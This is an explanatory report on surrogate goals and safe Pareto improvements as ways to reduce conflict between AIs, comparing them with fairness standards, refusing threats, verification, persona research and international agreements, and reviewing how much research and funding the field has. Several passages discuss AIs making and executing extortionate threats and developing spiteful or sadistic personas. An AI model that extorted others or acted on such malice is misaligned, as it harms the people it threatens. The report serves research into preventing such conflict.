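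The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also researches when to act. This research, which its *2025 Plans* calls "strategic readiness", includes modelling the effects of interventions to find the conditions in which they would robustly reduce s-risks. For 2026, CLR planned to study how its SPI work could backfire and which real-world developments would show that it was time to intervene. It hoped to hire one researcher for this.

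None of this fully answers the argument from cluelessness. Researchers can check an exception for every known danger, but DiGiovanni notes that the hardest factors to estimate may be undiscovered. An upper limit of 0.01 for b is therefore still a judgement, and someone who doubts it could be clueless about the exception too. Waiting for better evidence also has a downside if developers settle their rules in the meantime.

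## Comparison with other ways to reduce AI conflict

Surrogate goals and their alternatives act at different points in a dispute between AIs. DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining separates the commitments that AIs make beforehand, the bargaining itself and what each side does if bargaining fails. An agent has to adopt a surrogate goal beforehand, but the goal only changes what happens after bargaining fails. Fairness standards and policies of refusing threats also need early commitments, but they change what agents demand or accept during bargaining. Better verification, less malicious models, alignment and international agreements mostly act earlier, by making disputes rarer or easier to settle.

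### The two advantages claimed for safe Pareto improvements

DiGiovanni claims that safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which include surrogate goals, have two advantages. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair, and their bargaining power stays the same because each makes the demands it would have made anyway. Other ways of reducing conflict can backfire by changing those demands. If a method leads one side to demand more, the demands are more likely to clash, and if it leads one side to demand less, the other side can take advantage.

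DiGiovanni adds the condition that all else is equal, which excludes cases where agents demand more because they expect SPIs to be available. Each advantage also has a drawback. An SPI doesn't settle what is fair, so it doesn't produce a deal, and two AIs that each demand 60% of a resource still demand 120% in total. An SPI also leaves bargaining power unchanged, including an extortionist's.

### Shared standards of fair division

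If two agents accept the same standard of fairness, they can calculate a deal and have no reason to fight over it. Two well-known standards are based on how much each side gains compared with having no deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain from any acceptable deal.

Suppose A and B have to divide 100 units of computing power and get nothing if they disagree. A can use all of it, but B can use only 50 units. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, because A's maximum possible gain is twice B's. If each side insists on the solution that favours it, they demand about 117 units in total. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses these two solutions to show that cooperation can fail even when both sides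 know all the payoffs.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), using agents that learned separately, as the systems of two rival companies might. In one repeated game, the players get 4 and 1 if both choose the first option, 2 and 2 if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. The first option has the higher total, and the second is better for the worse-off player. Using a shared coin toss to pick the option gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which is the highest result when their payoffs are multiplied together. All three standards are impartial, but each leads to a different choice.

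Agents with fixed ways of playing often failed to cooperate in such games. Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could follow several standards and would look for one that the other side also accepted. These agents cooperated significantly more, but their flexibility can be exploited. If the first player accepts only the standard with the highest total payoff, a second player willing to accept any of the three gets a payoff of only 1.

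Fairness standards work better when the parties are in similar positions. If one option gives the first party 3 and the second party 2, and the other gives them 2 and 3, every impartial standard recommends a fair coin toss. Standards can also rule out extreme demands. If one option gives the parties 15 and 10 and the other gives them 1 and 11, no impartial standard favours the second option, although the second party would prefer it.

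SPIs therefore have an advantage over fairness standards when the parties' positions differ, though less of one if they also disagree about which SPI to use. Fairness standards also change bargaining power. An agent that expected to get 80% by threatening war loses 30 percentage points under an equal split, so it has a reason to reject the standard. But a fairness standard that both sides accept prevents the conflict altogether, including wars over resources that a surrogate goal could not redirect.

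### Refusing to give in to threats

An agent that never gives in to threats makes threatening it unprofitable, as long as others believe it will refuse. Bob can adopt this policy without Alice's agreement. But the policy harms her, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, so she has a reason to commit to her threat before Bob can commit to refusing it.

The policy also requires the agent to know what counts as a threat. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who has resolved to go straight may regard "swerve half the time or I'll crash into you" as a threat, while the other driver regards it as a fair proposal. If both refuse to give in to what they consider threats, they crash. Agents that refuse threats therefore still need some agreement on what each is fairly entitled to without threats.

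A softer policy is to refuse unfair demands only some of the time. In one version Yudkowsky proposed, Bob considers an equal split of 100 units fair, but Alice offers him only 40. He accepts slightly less than five sixths of the time, so she gets slightly less than 50 on average and gains nothing by asking for 60.

Bob loses little from this policy if a refusal leaves both sides with nothing. But if Alice can respond to a refusal by doing 1,000 units of harm to Bob without losing anything herself, he loses about 133 units on average. A surrogate goal could redirect that harm without making her unfair demand worthwhile. The two methods complement each other because occasional refusals discourage excessive demands and the surrogate goal makes refusals less dangerous. Neither guarantees a deal, though, since Alice may still demand 60 whatever Bob's policy is.

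Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on game theory, proposed a bargaining rule that makes threats less profitable in games where the players can pay each other. An older rule, the CoCo value, starts from the result of a fight in which each player tries to get ahead of the other, then splits the gain from avoiding the fight equally. In Alice's dispute with Bob, where her advertisements would cost her 2 and him 10, the CoCo value gives her 4. If the same advertisements would cost Bob 100, it gives her 49, so she has a reason to find more harmful threats.

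Diffractor's rule, the ROSE value (short for random-order surplus extraction), averages the payoffs from Alice committing first and from Bob committing first. Whoever goes second does what is best for themselves. If Alice can only choose whether to run the advertisements, threatening them gains her nothing, because running them would be worse for her than doing nothing. But if she can set the campaign to start automatically unless Bob leaves the market, then when she commits first, his best reply is to leave, which is worth 5 to her. When he commits first to staying, her best reply is to do nothing, which is worth 0. The rule therefore gives her 2.5, and she would still get 2.5 if the advertisements cost Bob 100.

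Diffractor called the rule threat-resistant because such conditional threats still win concessions, but these are proportional to what the threatener gains from the threats, not to the harm they do. The rule can also yield several deals for one dispute, which leaves the parties to bargain over which to choose. An agent that adopts it alone still faces threats from agents that demand more.

### One dispute under three methods

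Bob's dispute with Alice can show how a fairness standard, refusal and a surrogate goal compare. Alice threatens to run the advertisements unless Bob leaves a market that is worth 5 to each of them. If she carries out the threat, he loses 10 and she loses 2. Without any of the three methods, his agent refuses 10% of the time, so he expects to lose 5.5 and she expects to gain 4.3.

For the fairness standard, suppose Bob can give up part of the market and Alice gains whatever he loses. Take the outcome in which she runs the advertisements as the baseline. Under the Nash solution, he gives up 4, which leaves each of them 6 better off than the baseline. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, he gives up about 2.9. Bob might also argue that a fair division should ignore her threat, in which case he would give up nothing. If they insist on different standards and she runs the advertisements, he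 loses 10.

If Bob instead commits to never conceding and Alice believes him, she leaves him alone. But she may run the advertisements anyway if she has already committed to her threat or wants to build a reputation for carrying out threats.

With a surrogate goal, Bob's agent still refuses 10% of the time, and Bob is better off only if Alice aims at the surrogate. The table lists Bob's payoff first.

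| Bob's method | Alice cooperates | Alice does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| No change | −5.5, 4.3 | −5.5, 4.3 |
| Nash standard | −4, 4 | −10, −2 |
| Never concede | 0, 0 | −10, −2 |
| Surrogate goal | −4.5, 4.31 | −5.5, 4.3 |

Here, Alice cooperates by accepting the Nash deal, by leaving Bob alone when he won't concede, or by aiming at the surrogate. In the first two cases, she fails to cooperate by running the advertisements when Bob's agent won't give her more.

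Refusal gives Bob the best result if it works, but the surrogate goal is much safer if Alice does not cooperate. If she is equally likely to cooperate with each method, refusal is better for Bob than the surrogate goal only when that likelihood is above 50%, and the Nash standard is better only when it is above 90%.

Surrogate goals are most useful against the catastrophic threats that researchers worry about most, because the alternatives compare less well as the threat gets worse. Suppose the advertisements would make Bob lose 100 instead of 10. Refusal is then better than the surrogate only if Alice is at least 95% likely to cooperate, or at least 99.5% likely if Bob would lose 1,000. The Nash standard no longer protects Bob at all when he would lose 100, because the deal it recommends gives Alice the whole market.

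In practice, how likely Alice is to cooperate depends on the method. Refusal takes away the 4.3 she would otherwise expect, while the surrogate slightly increases that amount, so she has less reason to resist the surrogate. But she has to be almost certain that Bob's agent cares about burned money before she relies on the surrogate, and she might leave him alone without knowing anything about surrogate goals. If she always ignored the surrogate, refusal would be the better policy for Bob as long as it stopped at least 45% of her threats.

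These results also assume that Bob's agent doesn't refuse more often once it has the surrogate goal. If it does, adopting the goal alone can be as dangerous as never conceding.

### Verification and commitment technology

Verification lets agents check one another's strength, intentions or promises, and commitment technology lets them bind themselves to a course of action. Both act mainly before bargaining and can remove two causes of war, secrets and unenforceable promises.

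In the earlier example, A does not know whether B is strong or weak. It demands 90 of 100 units, which leads to a fight whenever B is strong. If A could inspect B first, it would demand 50 from a strong B and 90 from a weak one. They would never fight, and A's average payoff would rise from 60 to 70. But B would gain nothing, because A makes the offers and can keep the whole benefit. B might refuse the inspection unless A promised it a share of the gain.

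Commitments also solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. In an example from *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an agent commits to cooperate if and only if the other runs the same program, so two such agents will cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma is easier to solve than a bargaining problem because both agents prefer the same alternative to mutual defection. Being able to make commitments does not determine which deal to choose when the agents want different ones.

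*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents able to make credible commitments may also make credible threats, which helps extortionists and encourages brinkmanship. In Baumann's bargaining model, raising the credibility of Alice's threat from 50% to 100% doubles Bob's expected concession from 2 to 4. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also notes that others can exploit an inflexible commitment to cooperate, and compares it to Red Lobster's "Endless Shrimp" deal, which some people blamed for the restaurant chain's bankruptcy.

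Leskelä gives a reason to expect verification to help cooperation more than threats. Many ways of proving one's intentions require some effort from the other side, and a target has little reason to help an extortionist prove that a threat is real. A kidnapper could also hardly use a legally enforceable contract to commit to killing hostages.

Simple automatic devices are an exception. Anyone can see what they will do, so they suit destructive threats, but they are usually too crude to represent a complicated trade agreement. They can also go wrong when something unexpected happens. Leskelä mentions nuclear near-launches caused by unforeseen details such as unusual weather.

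Surrogate goals have the advantage of leaving bargaining power unchanged, whereas verification can shift it. A weak agent that has to reveal its weakness will get a worse deal, and an agent that can commit before its rival may get a better one. But surrogate goals depend on verification, because the threatener has to believe that the agent really has the surrogate goal. The two fields complement each other as long as researchers favour tools for checking cooperative commitments. Leskelä suggests, for instance, that a system built to verify commitments could include rules against verifying extortionate ones.

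### Preventing malicious traits

Surrogate goals offer little protection against an AI that wants people to suffer. The other main research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the *Model Persona Research Agenda*, aims to prevent such motives from developing. In it, CLR explains that it used to focus on suffering caused by conflict but now also considers AIs that would cause suffering for other reasons, particularly spite, sadism and a desire to punish.

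The agenda treats a persona as a bundle of traits that tend to occur together in a model's training text. Training that strengthens one trait may therefore bring out others. This could help explain why training on insecure code or unpopular tastes makes models behave badly in unrelated situations. CLR hopes to influence how models behave in situations that developers cannot train them on, including high-stakes ones.

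One of its methods is inoculation prompting, which Daniel Tan and others introduced in 2025. They add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training, then remove it when they use the model. In a simple test, every training example was in Spanish and capital letters. A model trained with an instruction saying that it always spoke Spanish learned to use capitals, but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. Training changes the model's general behaviour less because the instruction already accounts for the trait.

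According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of research, prompts similar to the method's training instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait. A 2026 variant reduced this problem to the level seen in models trained on clean data by mixing in safe examples with different prompts. These experiments used current language models, and no one knows how well the methods would prevent sadism in a far more powerful AI.

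A developer can use these methods without anyone's cooperation or any agreement about fairness. They protect against the developer's own model, but not against a spiteful model built by a rival. They may also weaken the AI's bargaining position. An AI that dislikes punishing others may be less willing to carry out threats, including threats meant to deter an attack, so a rival could demand more from it. This weaker position would be worth accepting if the alternative were an AI that enjoyed cruelty.

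The Center on Long-Term Risk argues in *A case for model persona research* that preventing malicious personas probably reduces the risks of both extinction and vast suffering. Surrogate goals have a narrower purpose, but they could prevent harm from an AI that has no malice and carries out a threat only to protect its reputation.

Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) describes a related backup plan. If people fail both to align AIs and to keep misaligned ones out of power, they may still be able to give those AIs somewhat better dispositions. Making a misaligned AI less spiteful, or more willing to use SPIs, would fit this plan.

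### Alignment, slower development and international agreements

Alignment aims to make AIs pursue what their principals want. This work takes place long before any dispute and could prevent conflicts that misaligned AIs would start. But aligned AIs can still fight each other if their principals want different things. Leskelä notes that the outcome could be disastrous if some AIs are well aligned, others are not, and they cannot reach a stable peace. A hostile rival can coerce an AI that cares about people by threatening to harm them terribly, so partial success at alignment could make surrogate goals more valuable.

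Slower development would give researchers more time to work on alignment, verification and SPIs before powerful AIs have to bargain. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project propose this in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In a July interview, Kokotajlo discussed how the United States and China could agree to slow down (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Such an agreement would delay the benefits of AI, and inspections could expose sensitive information. If one country slowed down alone, another might take the lead.

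Countries could also settle some disputes before they know who would win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, this gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement could instead give each of them 5,000.

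Such a deal would remove much of the reason to fight over resources, which surrogate goals cannot do. But the countries could still disagree about what is fair. Any division that gives each country more than 100 units is better for both than the gamble, so one might insist on 8,000 units and the other on 5,000. The deal also has to come early, because once one country is more than about 92% likely to win, it prefers the gamble to an equal split.

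Enforcement may be harder still, since no higher authority could force either country to share. Forethought suggests that the two could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, so that neither could win by cheating once. AI systems designed to enforce the agreement, even against the country that built them, might also help. But a rash agreement could last a very long time, and a surrogate goal is much easier to test on a small scale first.

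### The methods side by side

The table compares the methods in their usual forms. Alignment and the prevention of malicious traits share a row because developers would apply both during training.

| Method | Harm it addresses | Who must take part | If only one side adopts it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate goal | Executed threats | The target, and a threatener who aims at the surrogate | Little changes, if the target bargains as before | Principals make their agents bargain harder |
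| Fairness standard | Clashes over any division | Everyone in the dispute | The agents clash, or one exploits the other | Each side prefers a different standard |
| Refusal to concede | Extortion | The target, if others believe it | Fewer threats, but full harm from those carried out | Both sides refuse to back down |
| Verification and commitment | Conflict due to secrets or broken promises | Those who make commitments and those who check them | One side may reveal a weakness or commit first | Threats become more credible |
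| Alignment and prevention of malicious traits | Harm from AIs with hostile or cruel motives | Every developer of powerful AIs | Only that developer's AIs improve | Training fails in unfamiliar situations |
| Slower development and agreements | Races and wars over resources | Leading countries and companies | A rival may take the lead | Cheating, or a bad deal that lasts |

One side can adopt surrogate goals without much danger even if the other ignores them, which is unusual among ways to reduce AI conflict. But they address less of the harm than most of the alternatives.

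### Which methods compete for the same researchers

Most of these methods complement surrogate goals when used together, but some require the same researchers to develop them. Other theories of bargaining, such as fairness standards that cope with disagreement and rules that resist threats, compete most directly for researchers. Like the theory of SPIs, they require people who understand game theory and credible commitments. Clifton, for example, worked on fairness standards with Stastny and colleagues, and also on surrogate goals and renegotiation.

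The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) runs its research on personas and its work on SPIs as separate streams. The first is mostly experimental and the second mostly conceptual, so a theorist moved from one to the other might not be much use at first. But experiments on surrogate goals overlap more with the persona research. Maxime Riché and Filip Sondej helped to test surrogate goals in language models and also worked on how training shapes models' motives. Mia Taylor contributed to the idea of concession equivalence and to inoculation prompting. If any of them spent an extra month training models to respond to surrogate threats, they could have a month less for work on preventing malice.

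Verification competes less directly with surrogate goals, since much of it depends on people who study the inner workings of models or build secure hardware. Progress on verification would help surrogate goals even if these people knew nothing about them. International agreements mainly need diplomats, lawyers and policy specialists, who could not easily replace a game theorist. Work on these agreements may still compete with surrogate goals for donors' money and AI companies' attention.

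## How much work is done and how organisations rank it

About ten people have written all the public papers and posts devoted to surrogate goals or other SPIs, so one researcher joining or leaving the field noticeably changes the total effort.

### Papers and posts by year

The table counts works that are mainly about surrogate goals or SPIs, each under the year it first became public. It leaves out works that cover the idea in a single section, such as Clifton's 2020 agenda, and pages that only list other research.

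| Year | Papers | Posts, agendas and plans |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0 | 1 |
| 2018 | 0 | 1 |
| 2019 | 0 | 2 |
| 2020 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 1 | 1 |
| 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1 | 1 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| 2026 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 12 |

The total would rise from 18 to 20 if it included Yudkowsky's article and Oesterheld's post on the justification gap. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists 140 outputs since 2009 on its website and labels 13 of them as work on SPIs. Both counts rise sharply in 2026, but six of that year's eight works come from CLR, and several of those explain or plan research instead of reporting results.

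Eight people wrote the six papers. Oesterheld is an author of five, including *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025). DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé wrote the other. In November 2026, Sauerberg and Oesterheld listed the earlier papers on the theory in one sentence.

The count misses some work, such as Oesterheld's original proposal and the earlier joint research on concession equivalence that DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda draws on. People may therefore have worked on SPIs even in the table's empty years.

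### Groups and staff

Most of the work comes from CLR and the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, where Oesterheld has done much of his research. The two groups are closely connected. Oesterheld used to work at CLR. Sauerberg, now a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, was a summer fellow at CLR and a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Mellon lab, according to *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of a talk he gave in March.

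These connections make it easy for researchers to build on each other's results. They also make agreement between the groups weaker evidence than agreement between people who reached their views separately.

No organisation appears to have published the number of people working full-time on SPIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says in its mid-2026 update that DiGiovanni leads its SPI agenda and that "very limited capacity" has slowed progress. Six of its eight summer fellows worked on models' personas, one on broader strategy for reducing s-risks, and one, Ching Lam Choi, on SPIs. Sauerberg mentored Choi from outside CLR.

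CLR also ran a four-week online course on SPIs in August 2026, which took participants five to seven hours a week and ended with an optional paid project. CLR said it planned to hire for SPI research and would use the course to find candidates. The field may have had the equivalent of about four full-time researchers in 2026, but this is a guess because several of the people involved also work on other subjects.

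### Budgets and grants

There also seems to be no public figure for spending on surrogate goals or SPIs. The nearest is the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) *Budget*, which covers the whole organisation and divides spending by type of cost, not by research topic. For 2023, CLR planned for £2.06 million in income and about £809,000 in salaries and employer contributions. The salary figure is an upper limit on what CLR planned to spend on its own staff's SPI research that year, and the real amount was probably much lower.

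CLR's fundraising targets also cover all its work. It sought $770,000 towards its 2024 budget and $400,000 towards its 2026 budget. These were the amounts it still needed, so the drop does not show that CLR shrank by half.

Grants are also hard to attribute. The Future of Life Institute supported Oesterheld's work on one of the 2025 papers through a doctoral fellowship. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute gave CLR grants, but for research on spitefulness in AI models. None of this funding shows how the funders would rank surrogate goals against other projects.

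### How CLR's priorities changed

In 2018, Baumann wrote about surrogate goals on a CLR blog where researchers could explore their own ideas. The topic was not an official priority at CLR at first.

CLR's 2020 research agenda set out what CLR considered the most promising ways to avoid conflict between powerful AIs. Its inclusion of surrogate goals, in Section 4.2, was therefore an endorsement, but they were only one subject in an agenda that drew on fields from international relations to machine learning. CLR still describes the agenda as influential, especially for its work on SPIs, but calls its separate 2020 page on priority areas outdated.

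By 2023 the subject was more prominent. In a review of that year's work, Clifton, who then led CLR, listed "Commitment races and safe Pareto improvements" first among the research areas. The order may not be a ranking, but the entry shows that CLR was working on SPIs in a year when it published nothing devoted to them. DiGiovanni and colleagues released their paper on renegotiation in March 2024.

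For 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) planned to put most of its research effort into experiments with language models. It wanted a subject whose results outsiders could easily assess, because this would build its expertise, help it work with AI companies and give it a reputation as a leader in one area. It was considering models' personas, their behaviour in long interactions with one another, and AI assistance with strategic research. The plans did not mention SPIs. CLR explained its choice by the benefits of experimental work and did not report finding a flaw in SPIs.

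CLR also changed its leadership that year. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January, and Mia Taylor, who took over as research director, left in August. By the end of the year, CLR had settled on personas and SPIs as its two main subjects. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that CLR was excited about SPIs both for reducing the harm of AI conflict and for acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate by reasoning about each other's choices. As far as CLR knows, others who have thought a lot about s-risks broadly agree, but the review doesn't name them or explain why SPIs ranked above other conceptual topics.

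CLR gave SPIs less weight in its hiring plans than in its research plans. It sought funding for one to three experimental researchers, a researcher on when to intervene against s-risks and a community coordinator, but not for a new SPI researcher. Its plan to hire for SPIs came after it published the April 2026 agenda. In that agenda, CLR justifies the priority it gives SPIs mainly by the danger of lock-out and by open questions about when agents would choose to take part.

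### What others have said

Baumann wrote in 2018 that surrogate goals "might be one of the most promising approaches" to reducing the harm from threats. He was comparing them only with other responses to threats. Baumann is now a trustee of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), according to CLR's *Transparency*, so his support and CLR's are not independent.

In a 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said the idea of surrogate goals had seemed crazy to him at first, but he became "significantly more enthusiastic" after considering a version that Oesterheld had submitted for a prize. He wanted people to study it further, though he found it extremely complicated to work out whether it would succeed. He expected it to make less difference than simpler measures, such as avoiding situations in which people threaten each other, and thought progress on those would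 be easier.

Christiano suggested a variant in which anyone who can prove that a threat would have worked receives slightly more than the threat would have earned, without having to make it. In the dispute between Alice and Bob, Alice expects to gain 4.3 from threatening the advertisements and Bob expects to lose 5.5. If Alice proved this and Bob gave up a share of the market worth 4.4, both would be better off and nobody would burn any money. But Bob would have to judge how strong Alice's position was, which he wouldn't have to do with a surrogate goal, and the payment might encourage others to prepare threats.

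Christiano's view of the wider problem helps explain the modest ranking. He put the chance that executed threats would create significant harm at around 1%, and said his estimate of how bad the result would be was unstable. If the worst possible future is as bad as the best one is good, a 1% chance means an expected loss of at most about 1% of the best future's value, but if the worst is 99 times as bad, the expected loss could be almost all of that value. Christiano gave most weight to moral views between these two, and some to views on which the worst outcomes matter vastly more.

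In a January 2024 list of projects for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden also ranked surrogate goals below his favourite projects in cooperative AI, which were about shaping models' personalities, for instance to make them less spiteful. Implementing surrogate goals and SPIs came next, among a few other promising projects.

Other references mention surrogate goals without ranking them. The Cooperative AI Foundation invited Sauerberg to open its series of talks, but did not compare the subject with others. In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues presented surrogate goals as one specific idea for reducing conflict between AIs, without claiming that it was the best. In the agenda, DiGiovanni thanks Christiano, Finnveden, Chi Nguyen and four others for significant input, but says they do not necessarily fully endorse its strategy.

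All of these people and organisations think surrogate goals deserve some attention. CLR is the only organisation among them that has made the idea a main priority. Christiano and Finnveden compared it with specific alternatives and each preferred something else, but they did so before the first published experiments with language models.

### What the small number of researchers means

Suppose doubling the effort on a problem always solves another 10% of it. Adding one researcher to a field of four then solves about 3.2% of the problem, while adding one to a field of 40 solves about 0.36%. If the two problems are equally important, the researcher does about nine times as much good in the smaller field.

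But the field may be small because informed people judged the idea weak. Suppose someone who doesn't yet know the field's size thinks the idea has a 50% chance of being good. Suppose also that a good idea has a 30% chance of still having so few researchers after ten years, and a weak one an 80% chance. Learning that the field is small should then lower the person's estimate to about 27%. If the larger field's idea still has a 50% chance of being good, the smaller field's advantage falls from nine times to about five.

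The adjustment should be much smaller if hardly anyone has examined the idea. If a good idea would have had a 75% chance of remaining this obscure, the estimate falls only to 48%. The adjustment should depend on how many capable people studied surrogate goals and then abandoned them, which can't be inferred from the number of current researchers.

People who have studied the idea have reached different conclusions. Christiano became more positive after thinking about it. Kovarik raised a serious objection but still thought SPIs might work better for AIs than for people. DiGiovanni and colleagues toned down some of their claims but kept working on the subject.

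Lack of money and staff may explain part of the neglect. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) reports that CLR cut its planned 2023 budget by 30% because of a funding shortfall, and that staff took voluntary pay cuts. CLR later lost several staff members. Problems like these could hold back work on an idea regardless of its merit.

The work may also have seemed too early. Researchers could not test surrogate goals in language-based agents until capable language models existed, and outside participants in CLR's February 2026 workshop still wanted clearer concepts. If this is the main reason for the neglect, interest should grow as companies let AI agents negotiate. The increase in publications in 2026 fits this explanation, but most of it comes from one organisation's decision to expand its agenda.

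Unusual moral views may be another reason. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, argues that s-risk reduction suffers from its association with particular ethical views and from apparent conflicts with other moral aims. These problems could discourage people who would otherwise find surrogate goals useful. The Carnegie Mellon research relies much less on such views, since its examples include business disputes and wars that almost anyone would want to avoid.

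A survey of researchers outside CLR could help separate these explanations. They could be asked how likely surrogate goals are to work, whether research on them would be more useful later, and how much weight they give to preventing extreme suffering. If most doubted the mechanism after reading the main papers, its neglect would count against it. If they thought it would work but cared less about s-risks, a donor who cared more could reasonably disagree with their priorities.

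Asking people who worked on the idea why they stopped would also help. The last works by Baumann and Kovarik in the count date from 2019 and 2021, and either may have stopped because they doubted the idea's prospects or for unrelated reasons. CLR's hiring will provide more evidence. If CLR offers paid positions and many suitable people apply, a lack of jobs was probably holding the field back.

### What one more researcher could do

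If the estimate of four researchers is right, one more would increase the effort by about a quarter. Judging by the publication record, a year of full-time work might produce one substantial paper or several shorter pieces. Newcomers would first need time to learn the subject, and DiGiovanni would have to spend some time supervising them.

Two people can make progress on this topic. In a November 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld worked out when players' promises to destroy some of their own gains make an SPI possible in two-player games, and found an efficient way to choose among the available SPIs. In one of their examples, every possible SPI improves the first player's payoffs and leaves the second player's unchanged. One of the improvements would otherwise also benefit the second player, so the SPI works only if that player commits to destroying the extra gain. The result answers a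 precise question but does not show that real AIs would use such an agreement.

A theorist could instead check whether the argument for renegotiation still holds when one AI commits first, or fix the version in which an AI offers its fallback too freely. DiGiovanni's agenda already describes both problems, so a newcomer would not have to spend months looking for a question. A negative answer would also be useful, because CLR could then avoid recommending a policy that rivals could exploit.

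Someone who prefers experiments could join the tests of whether models make commitments that rule out SPIs. In a guide to those tests, DiGiovanni invites collaborators and offers them access to private code. Finnveden also suggests testing whether a model keeps its surrogate goal when it modifies itself or designs a successor, which none of the works counted here has done. A researcher could give a model a surrogate goal, ask it to write instructions for another agent, and measure how often the second agent responds to surrogate threats as it should.
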